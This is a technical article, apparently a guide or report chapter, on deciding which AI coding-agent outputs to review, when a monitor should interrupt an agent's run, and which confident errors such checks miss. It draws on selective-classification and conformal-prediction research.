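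*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out Chow's rule for pattern recognition. The rule is to accept a case if the expected loss from accepting it is lower than the loss from passing it to somebody else, and to pass it on if the expected loss is higher. The expected loss is the loss from an error multiplied by the probability of an error.

A *selection function* is a rule that assigns 1 to the cases the team accepts without a check and 0 to the others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best selection function has the same form whether the team starts from a cost, an error limit or a budget. The team accepts every case with an expected loss below some cut-off and checks every case above it, so it can keep the same score when its goal changes.

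Reviewers may need to choose at random among cases that tie at the cut-off. If 500 changes share the highest risk tier and reviewers have time for 200, they should check a random 200.

### The risk–coverage curve

Checking more work lowers the error rate in the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this the risk–coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A *risk–coverage curve* shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. Of the team's 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty, and 60 of those are among the 200 changes with the highest failure scores. Suppose the next four groups of 200 contain 22, 11, 5 and 2 faulty changes.

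| Changes read | Coverage | Faulty changes left unread | Selective risk | Fault rate in the last 200 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% | – |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5% | 30% |
| 400 | 60% | 18 | 3% | 11% |
| 600 | 40% | 7 | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 800 | 20% | 2 | 1% | 2.5% |

A team that tolerates a selective risk of 5% can stop reading after 200 changes. The next 200 have a fault rate of 11%, but the limit applies to the average across all unread changes, so the many safe ones offset the doubtful ones. A team that wants no unread change to have more than a 5% chance of being faulty would have to read at least 600.

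### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

Suppose the team reads every change that scores above a fixed threshold, which 200 changes now exceed. If its agents take on riskier work next month, 400 changes may exceed that threshold. The reviewers would then have twice as much to read, and a queue would build up. With a fixed budget, they would still read only 200 and let through another 200 that they would have read a month earlier. In a quiet month, they would have to read safe changes to reach 200.

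*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that a budget suits teams limited mainly by how fast people can review flagged cases. A budget also needs only a good ranking, whereas a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a change is faulty, *d* the chance that a check finds the fault, *L* the loss the team avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is worthwhile if it lowers the total, which happens when:

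*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*dL*)

If a check costs 50, a fault costs 2,000 and reviewers find 70% of faults, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 50 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 3.6%. Chow's rule is the special case in which reviewers find every fault.

The team in the table should therefore read its first three groups, with fault rates of 30%, 11% and 5.5%, and leave the other two unread. Reading the second and third groups would cost 20,000 and avoid 46,200 in losses, so a budget of 200 changes is too small.

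The threshold falls as the possible loss rises.

| Loss avoided by finding a fault | Check if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 200 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.36% |
| 200,000 | 0.036% |

If the loss is below about 71, a check is never worth 50. If the loss is very large, the team should check all work of that kind, because no failure score described so far could reliably distinguish a 0.03% risk from a 0.05% risk. Anthropic does something similar when it reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code.

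Samani and Atkeson advise also counting the check's errors. If reviewers wrongly send back 5% of sound changes, at a cost of 300 each, the threshold rises from 3.6% to 4.6%.

Wrong rejections matter more when the check costs little. An automated check might cost 1 and find faults at the rate GPT-4 did on block-moving plans (7 of 45). If it never rejected sound work, it would be worth running on any change with more than a 0.3% chance of a fault. If it had GPT-4's rate of one wrong rejection in 55, and each again cost 300, the threshold would be 2%.

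The formula also assumes that finding a fault prevents the loss, which depends on what the team does after the alarm.

### When some errors cost more than others

Ranking changes by probability alone is wrong if the possible losses differ. For example, if three changes each cost 50 to check and each check has a 70% chance of finding a fault, the ranking would treat them as equal even if a fault in one would cause a larger loss.

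| Change | Chance of a fault | Loss from a fault | Expected loss avoided by a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | 20% | 100 | 14 |
| Filter in an internal report | 10% | 2,000 | 140 |
| Payment calculation | 2% | 50,000 | 700 |

A reviewer who started with the item most likely to be wrong would read the help page first, even though it's the only one of the three not worth checking. Franc and colleagues call a score *proper* if it ranks cases by expected loss. An error probability gives that ranking only when all errors cause the same loss.

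Checks can also differ in cost, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own cost. A team with limited hours should divide the expected loss a check avoids by the time the check takes, as in effort-aware evaluation. If the payment calculation took ten times as long to review as the report filter, checking it would avoid an expected loss of 1.4 per unit of time, compared with 2.8 for the filter, so the team should check the filter first.

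Nobody can estimate these losses precisely, but sorting changes into rough classes by loss is enough to help. Getting each change's loss right to within a factor of ten may improve the ranking more than a slightly better failure score would.

### Limiting the error rate in accepted work

A team could choose its cut-off by drawing a risk–coverage curve from past work, but the cut-off that looks best on that sample may do so by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that accounts for this and keeps the true error rate below a chosen limit with high probability.

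The method starts with a sample of cases with known answers, sorted by confidence. It tries a cut-off in the middle, counts the errors among the cases above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If that limit is below the target, the next cut-off accepts more cases. Otherwise, it accepts fewer. Each try halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 takes 13 tries.

The upper limit *b* is the solution of a binomial equation:

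Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*

Here *m* is the number of accepted cases in the sample, *k* is the number of errors among them, and *δ* is the chance of being wrong that the team will tolerate. The upper limit *b* is the true error rate at which a sample would have *k* errors or fewer with probability *δ*. For example, six errors in 300 accepted cases is a rate of 2%, but with *δ* at 5% the upper limit is 3.9%. Because the method tests several cut-offs, it divides *δ* by the number tested.

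The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of sample, the selective risk is no higher than the target. The selective risk is an average over all accepted cases, so the error rate in one kind of work can be much higher. The guarantee requires the sample and the future cases to be independent draws from the same source. It holds even if the score is bad, but the team can then accept very few cases.

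Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that classified small photographs with an error rate of about 6.5%. They set a target error rate of 1% and a *δ* of 0.1%, and used about 5,000 labeled images to choose the cut-off. The rule accepted 79% of new images, and the network misclassified 0.9% of those.

### Limiting failures across all tasks

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help.

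Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model proposes four actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. An option counts as plausible if its probability reaches a cut-off, which Ren and colleagues set using 400 scenarios with known right answers. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method uses the highest cut-off that the right answer's probability reached in at least 341 of those scenarios.

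If that cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new scenarios, so a team with an unlucky calibration set could fall short of the target success rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut-off, which ensures the target rate for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, that means setting the cut-off as if the target were about 89%.

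For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. This avoids multiplying confidence across steps whose errors are correlated. On a sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot's plans were right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials.

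The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios and that people always give the right help. It covers the plan but not the robot's movements. In an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded.

It also limits failures across all tasks, including those where somebody helped, rather than the error rate on tasks the robot did alone. In the kitchen, with a failure limit of 15%, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks. If all the permitted failures were among the other 33%, the robot would fail almost half of the tasks it did alone. In the tests in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), when the data changed, conformal sets exceeded a 10% limit on selective risk (the error rate on work done without help) in a third to a half of cases.

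### Limiting false alarms during a run

Monitoring a run after every step creates many chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs would set off at least one. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of successful runs that ever set off an alarm, however long the runs last.

E-valuator works with any verifier, a model that scores the trajectory after each step. It needs past runs with known outcomes, which it splits in two. On the first half, it trains a classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success, *g*, from the scores so far. It then calculates how much more common such scores are in failing runs than in successful ones:

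*M* = (1 − *g*) / *g* × *π* / (1 − *π*)

Here *π* is the overall success rate. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 20% chance of success, *M* is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

E-valuator then records the highest *M* reached by each successful run in the second half. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that, with a chosen probability over the calibration data, at most a chosen share of future successful runs will exceed it. This requires future runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs.

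A calibrated verifier doesn't provide this protection. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, applied here to 100,000 runs, the verifier correctly gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance of 1% or less would stop 495 of the 995 runs that would otherwise succeed.

With a false-alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones on HotpotQA. Stopping runs when the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failures but also flagged 60% of successes. A 40% limit is very loose, and the verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on the six datasets. The datasets contain questions and mathematics problems rather than long coding tasks.

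E-valuator limits false alarms but not the number of failures that go unflagged. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the roles of successful and failing runs would limit missed failures instead. That version would be more useful to a team deciding what to leave unread.

The same limit of 5% therefore permits very different results. The table applies each guarantee to 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty.

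| Method | What the 5% limit covers | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Accepted changes | 40 faulty changes among 800 accepted |
| KnowNo | All tasks, with or without help | 50 failures among 1,000 |
| E-valuator | Successful runs | 45 false alarms among 900, and any number of missed faults |
| E-valuator with roles swapped | Failing runs | 5 missed faults among 100, and any number of false alarms |

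### What a small sample can certify

Even a sample without a single error leaves some doubt. To certify an error rate below *α* with a chance *δ* of being wrong, a team needs at least ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*) error-free cases. With *δ* at 5%, that gives:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Only cases that the rule would accept count towards these numbers. Trying several cut-offs on the same sample raises the number of cases needed, from 299 to 554 if 13 are tried.

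A good rule is likely to fail if it is tested on the smallest sample that would let it pass. If the rule's true error rate is 2%, 59 accepted cases will be error-free only 30% of the time. A sample of 240 can contain up to six errors and still show that the error rate is below 5%, so the same rule would pass about 80% of the time.

The labels also have to be right. If the people labeling the sample find only 70% of the faults, then when the certified limit is 1%, the true limit is about 1.4%.

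Repeated runs of the same task provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a judge model can decide whether an agent's run succeeded without a person reading the run. In one collection, 512 runs of 32 web tasks contained about as much information as 39 independent runs. A standard method that treated the runs as independent let the judge reject 98% of them, with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, instead of the 5% the method was supposed to guarantee. Only 16% of the runs had succeeded, so a judge could reject almost all of them and still appear accurate.

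The alternative resamples whole tasks many times and accepts a cut-off only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all the resamples. The method is approximate, but in simulations with at least 20 tasks, it accepted a cut-off with an error rate above the limit in no more than 1% of trials. Methods with strict proofs certified no cut-off on any of the seven real collections.

With a limit of 10%, a small trained judge could decide 30% of tool-use runs and 59% of runs on live websites, but these decisions were rejections of failed runs. The judge could rarely certify a decision to accept a run as successful, which is the kind needed to leave work unread. On the larger of two code-repair collections, it couldn't certify any decisions, because hidden tests determined the outcome and the trajectory didn't show their results. Recalibrating a judge's scores can't fix this, since the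 certificate depends only on their order.

### When the tasks or the model change

A guarantee on the failure rate among accepted tasks can fail when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent is as reliable as before on each kind of task. Suppose an agent fails 3% of easy tasks and 15% of medium ones, and a rule accepts all the easy tasks and a random fifth of the medium ones. With 400 tasks of each kind, the rule accepts 480, of which 24 (5%) fail. With 200 easy tasks and 600 medium ones, it accepts 320, of which 24 (7.5%) fail.

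*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar shift towards harder questions. The error rate for a Qwen model's answers exceeded a 10% limit in nearly half of the trials with a single threshold, but in none with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. For a Gemma model, whose scores ranked answers poorly, separate thresholds only reduced violations from 15% of trials to 11%.

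*SHIFT-JEV* recommends calibrating one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately altered data, then using the stricter of the two. It found that separate thresholds added little, because the altered data rarely required a stricter one. They probably help only when the same score corresponds to different error rates in different groups, which a team can check in its own records. The paper also recommends reporting coverage, the share of cases the rule accepts, alongside any violations of the error limit, because a rule that accepts nothing never violates the limit.

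Some thresholds work on data they weren't set on. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another. The error rates stayed fairly close to their targets, though not as close as on the original collection. Both collections test similar skills, so the result doesn't show that a threshold set on bug fixes would work for database migrations.

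A new model can make the rule unsuitable even if the tasks stay the same, especially if the agent itself decides when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the confidence level at which different models hand a decision to a person. That level differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Upgrading the model in such an agent could greatly change how much work reaches reviewers, even with the same rule.

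After the model changes, a team should therefore label a new sample before relying on its old cut-off. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 59 code changes takes about 15 hours, and reviewing 240 takes 60 hours. If the provider may update the model without notice, Samani and Atkeson suggest giving older results less weight so that the estimate follows the model's current performance.

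## When acting on an alarm helps and when it harms

An alarm is only useful if the team's response to it works. A false alarm about finished work wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but one that interrupts an agent can make it fail a task it would have completed. Studies of interrupting agents have found both gains and very large losses, and the alarm's accuracy was a poor predictor of which would occur.

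### Inspecting finished work and changing a run

An *inspection* examines finished work without changing it. An *intervention* changes what the agent does, for example by undoing its last action, adding a warning to the text it reads, handing its task to a stronger model, or stopping the agent.

Inspecting work can't make it worse, as long as the reviewer leaves sound work alone. But a reviewing agent that also edits the code can do the same kind of damage as an intervention, as self-review did in Patel and colleagues' tests.

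### Recovery and disruption rates

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measure an intervention's effect by running the same tasks with and without it. One of their comparisons used the small model Qwen-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions.

| | Succeeded with interventions | Failed with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without (58) | 47 | 11 |
| Failed without (42) | 7 | 35 |

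The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, here 7 of 42, or 17%. The *disruption rate*, *d*, is the share of successes that it turns into failures, here 11 of 58, or 19%. If *p* is the failure rate without the intervention, then recoveries add *p* × *r* to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − *p*) × *d*:

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

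In this example the change is 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of four percentage points. The intervention helps only if *p* × *r* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *d*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The agent failed 42% of the time, below the 53% failure rate at which acting on alarms would break even here. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, acting on alarms helps only when the recovery rate is more than nine times the disruption rate.

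Stopping a run without a retry has a recovery rate of zero, so it can only lower the success rate. The tokens saved have to justify that loss. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stop runs using rules based on simple signs, such as a repeated action or a tool error. With a small coding agent, the rules saved 34% of tokens but stopped 14% of the runs that would have succeeded. By those figures, the share of tasks solved fell from 18.3% to about 15.8%.

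### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that estimates, at each step, the probability that the run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks left out of training. When the estimate passed 60%, one version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and another added a warning. The table shows success rates on HotpotQA. The last two columns give estimated rates, the first if alarms went off only in runs that would have failed, and the second if the team ran every task twice and always picked the better result.

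| Agent's model | No intervention | With the critic | With perfect alarms | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% | 65% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% | 75% | 77% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% | 68% | 75% |

Even in the best version, the critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 percentage points. All the disruptions Vasudev and colleagues found came from interrupting the agent in its first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one run, an agent immediately and correctly identified which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic's alarm made it search instead, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

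Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to absorb corrections matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their results only partly support this, since perfect alarms would have turned MiniMax's loss of 26 points into a gain of four. The critic also raised frequent false alarms despite its high AUROC. In the Qwen comparison above, 78 of the 100 runs had at least three interventions, but only 42 would have failed without any, so the critic interrupted at least 36 runs that would have succeeded. Its AUROC also pools steps from different tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn that this can misrepresent how well a monitor suits intervention.

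Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, since Qwen's best result at any threshold was 54%, below the 57% it achieved alone. A rule that ignored the critic and banned interventions before step 5 reached 53%, so the critic added little.

### Testing an intervention on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, to estimate the three rates. A team should then deploy the intervention only if the agent's failure rate is clearly above break-even.

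One test used Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In a pilot of 50 tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate was about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the intervention should help, by about 4.5 percentage points according to the formula. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

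The pilot predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. The agent failed 94% of the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's recovery and disruption rates imply a gain of about eight points, but the observed gain was three. The disruption rate was also a rough estimate, because the agent failed 89% of the pilot's 50 tasks and so succeeded on only five or six. For a reliable agent, the same rates would do far more harm than good. If an agent failed 100 of 1,000 tasks, the intervention would rescue 12 runs and spoil 504.

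Some apparent recoveries and disruptions happen by chance, because two ordinary runs of the same task can end differently. If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs will disagree half the time even if the intervention does nothing. This inflates both the recovery rate and the disruption rate, but on average it doesn't bias the net change in success. Running the agent twice without the intervention would show how much the rates are inflated.

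Testing an intervention on a reliable agent requires a much larger pilot. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and the intervention recovers 20% of those failures but disrupts 2% of the tasks that would have succeeded. A pilot of 500 tasks would produce about ten recoveries and nine disruptions, which is too close to tell whether the intervention helps.

A team also has to repeat the pilot when it changes models, because an intervention that helps one agent may harm its replacement. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives coding agents feedback during a run. It raised the success rate of the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. A stronger agent fails less often, so feedback can rescue fewer of its runs and disrupt more of them.

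### Predicting the value of intervening

A failure score estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, but the team also needs to know what will happen if they interrupt it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show that two runs with the same risk of failure can need opposite responses.

Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues. A stronger model could finish run A 80% of the time, but run B only 10% of the time, perhaps because the agent has already broken something. If a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff costs 0.05, the expected values are:

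| | Continue | Hand over | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −0.64 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Run B | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0 |

The team should hand over run A and quit run B, but a rule based only on the failure score would treat them alike.

Zhang and colleagues measured these values by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and trying each option from there. One option was to hand the task to an expert planner built into the environment. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%.

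They then trained one predictor to predict failure and another to predict the value of handing over, with the same inputs, type of model and method of choosing cut-offs. They compared the two by *regret*, the average difference in value between the best option and the one chosen. Training on the value of handing over instead of on failure cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09.

Recalibration couldn't achieve this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. In a separate test, it reduced the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

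The next experiment used 300 new tasks and a real handoff to GPT-5.4. After each step, the system could let the agent continue, hand over the task or quit.

| Rule | Tasks solved | Tasks handed over | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Use the failure score | 37% | 48% | 27% |
| Predict the value of each option | 45% | 35% | 28% |

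The system that predicted the value of each option solved more tasks with fewer handoffs than the other system. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the training target, because the two systems also used different inputs. The better system's average value was only 0.02, compared with −0.01 for quitting every task after one step, because its failures and costs nearly cancelled out its successes.

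The gain was much smaller on other benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues tested only recorded runs. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on simulated science experiments, from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was only to have the same model answer again. When they replaced that second attempt with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from about 0.03 to 0.13, so the main limitation there was probably the weak intervention, not the prediction of when it would help.

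Trying both options from each point takes about twice as long as letting the agent continue. In a separate test, running only a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the gain. But the method works only on tasks that the team can replay, which is easy in a simulated house and difficult on a live website.

### Whether, where and how to steer

An agent's uncertainty might help decide which step to correct and how, as well as whether to intervene at all. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 measures of uncertainty, including token probabilities and P(True), on 1,864 runs by two open models. They went back to every step except the last, applied one of four corrections and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The corrections were a prompt to reflect, a critique, the next action from a stronger model, and advice based on past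 failures.

Uncertainty was moderately useful for deciding whether to intervene. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the 14 uncertainty measures together detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But every type of correction lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded. The most harmful type lowered it by 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

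The measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the steps where a correction helped. For Qwen, P(True) was worse than chance at detecting failures, with an AUROC of 0.44, but it was the most consistent measure for finding those steps. Its median rank correlation with the benefit of the advice at each step was still only 0.15.

In recoverable runs, the step judged to be the first error was usually in the last third of the run, while corrections helped most in the middle. The faulty step may therefore be the wrong place to intervene, even if a tool can find it.

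Uncertainty didn't help choose the type of correction. The best steps for applying one type were almost unrelated to the best steps for applying another. Choosing a type at each step did no better than always using advice based on past failures.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS, which uses all 14 measures to predict how much a correction would help. They set its threshold to disturb no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. The gains ranged from 1 point for Qwen on AppWorld to 26 points for Qwen on ALFWorld. By contrast, correcting every run once lowered Qwen's results on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

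The results also support Zhang and colleagues' argument about training targets, though less strongly for live runs. When the monitor could go back after a run had finished, Gemma solved 73.4% of AppWorld tasks with VoS and 69.3% with a monitor trained on failure labels. When the monitor had to decide during the run, the figures were 73.6% and 72.5%. VoS needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models, and training it requires rerunning the agent from many different steps.

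### Letting the agent correct itself

Agents fix many of their own mistakes, so an error isn't always a reason to intervene. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents fixed 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks without help. These fixes took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web. An alarm that waited two steps would therefore avoid interrupting the agent for about a quarter of desktop errors.

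Waiting may become more useful as agents improve. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%. But some recoveries took dozens of steps, and fixing only some errors didn't seem to help. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed some and 21% when they fixed none.

Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor that, as soon as an agent made an error, predicted whether the agent would fix it. It found 59% to 75% of the errors that agents left unfixed, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They didn't test any interventions, so it is unclear whether acting on these warnings would raise the success rate.

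### Interventions that disrupt less

Keeping an agent's earlier work can make an intervention much less disruptive. Wang and colleagues tested a monitor on Qwen3.6-27B. With the looser alarm setting, 27.5% of the runs it wrongly stopped failed after a fresh restart, but only 8.8% failed when the new run could reuse the stopped run's edits.

*TwinCheck* (2026) reports even less disruption from a verification method for agents whose tools change stored data. On 159 tasks, the method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 45.3% to 58.5% by recovering 21 failing runs. On another 160 tasks, it recovered 16. Across both sets, it disrupted none of the 149 runs that would have succeeded without it, so the true disruption rate is probably below 2%. The recovery rate was 22%, so the break-even failure rate would be about 8% at most. If those rates held for other work, the method could help even an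 agent that fails only 10% of its tasks.

### Checking every action before it takes effect

Some checks are fast enough to run on every action, so a team doesn't have to predict which actions are risky. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests programs that apply fixed rules to an agent's commands and code edits before they take effect.

The command check tests whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether its help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It typically took 2.55 milliseconds. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the third test, when the check failed to extract a valid option from the help text.

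Skipping one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more errors. This result makes the change look better than it is, because none of the invalid commands in the test used that kind of option.

Even a 7% false-alarm rate produces mostly false warnings if errors are rare. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the check would catch 19 and wrongly flag about 69 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two parts of the check, and just warning the agent if only an option looks suspicious. A warning could still distract an agent from a correct plan, and Althoubi didn't measure this in live runs.

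For code edits, the check looks for the text the agent wants to replace, which avoids a serious problem with specifying only line numbers. If somebody adds a line near the top of a file, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 will overwrite the wrong code without an error message. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused 99.1% of line-number edits to damage the file this way.

A program that rejected ambiguous edits made only one such mistake in 8,320 trials. But when the surrounding code had changed, it applied only 51% of single edits correctly, compared with 98% for a program that accepted looser matches. The agent can usually fix a rejected edit easily by rereading the file and trying again.

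Checking tool calls can also prevent repeated actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that verifies each call. When tool faults were common, the wrapper raised the success rate for activating a customer's account from 64% to 100%. It made little difference to an invoice task, where the agent already succeeded 96% of the time. The wrapper seems most useful for actions that would do harm if repeated, such as sending a message.

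These checks can't detect a valid action that is the wrong one, such as a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder. The invalid commands and altered files in Althoubi's tests were artificial, and the only real agent output was 51 valid commands and edits, so the catch rate on agents' own mistakes is unknown.

### Choosing a response

A team should check actions before they take effect if it can't easily undo them. A program can block definite errors, while a person approves actions that could cause large losses, such as payments or database deletions. If a mistake does no harm until somebody accepts the work, as with most code changes, the team should let the agent finish and then inspect the result.

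If inspection or a test finds a failure, retrying makes sense when the agent often succeeds at that kind of task and the team can reliably recognize a good result. Vasudev and colleagues' estimates suggest that choosing the better of two complete runs can improve results more than correcting one run midway, but only if the team can tell which run is better. The new run should be able to keep or discard the earlier edits.

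Handing a task over makes sense when another model or a person is much more likely to succeed. To test this, the team can have the same agent retry a sample of failed tasks and have the proposed replacement attempt them too. If the replacement rarely does better, handing over just adds cost. When neither a retry nor a handoff is likely to be worth its cost, the team should stop and record the task as unfinished.

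A team should consider intervening during a run when runs are long or expensive, or when mistakes become harder to repair later. It should not interrupt the agent's first few steps unless an action could do lasting damage, and it should limit the share of successful runs it interrupts. If a pilot doesn't show that intervening raises the success rate, or saves enough to justify a lower one, the team should stop intervening and use the alarm to decide which finished work to inspect.

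## Errors that targeted checks miss

The hypothetical team that reads 200 of its 1,000 changes misses 40 faults in the other 800. Because the team skips changes that resemble sound work, these faults aren't a random sample of the agent's errors, and the same kinds of fault can get through every week.

### Confident errors

A score based on a model's uncertainty can flag errors the model makes when it is unsure, which researchers call *known unknowns*. The same score misses *unknown unknowns*, which are errors the model makes with high confidence, because it ranks those answers as safe.

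Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a system that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Checking the pages the system is unsure about finds few of the hateful pages it confidently passes as harmless. The researchers instead paid people up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the system, with more for errors it made more confidently. The system misclassified 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores. In a quarter of the errors people found, the system had been completely confident that the page was harmless. The comparison leaves out the time people spent searching for pages, so it makes the method look more efficient than it is.

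*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains how such errors arise. Suppose a classifier's training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. The classifier can tell them apart by color alone, so it will confidently label a white dog as a cat. It will do the same with other white dogs, so finding one of these errors helps to find the rest.

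Their search method groups similar cases that the classifier labeled with similar confidence, has a person check some from each group, and then concentrates on the groups where errors turn up. This works only if the recorded features distinguish the cases the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* instead derives simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and has people look for counterexamples, such as a white dog for the rule "white animals are cats."

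Coding agents can also be wrong in the same way every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Newer models have since replaced those four.

| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five wrong fixes | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% |
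| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 80% |

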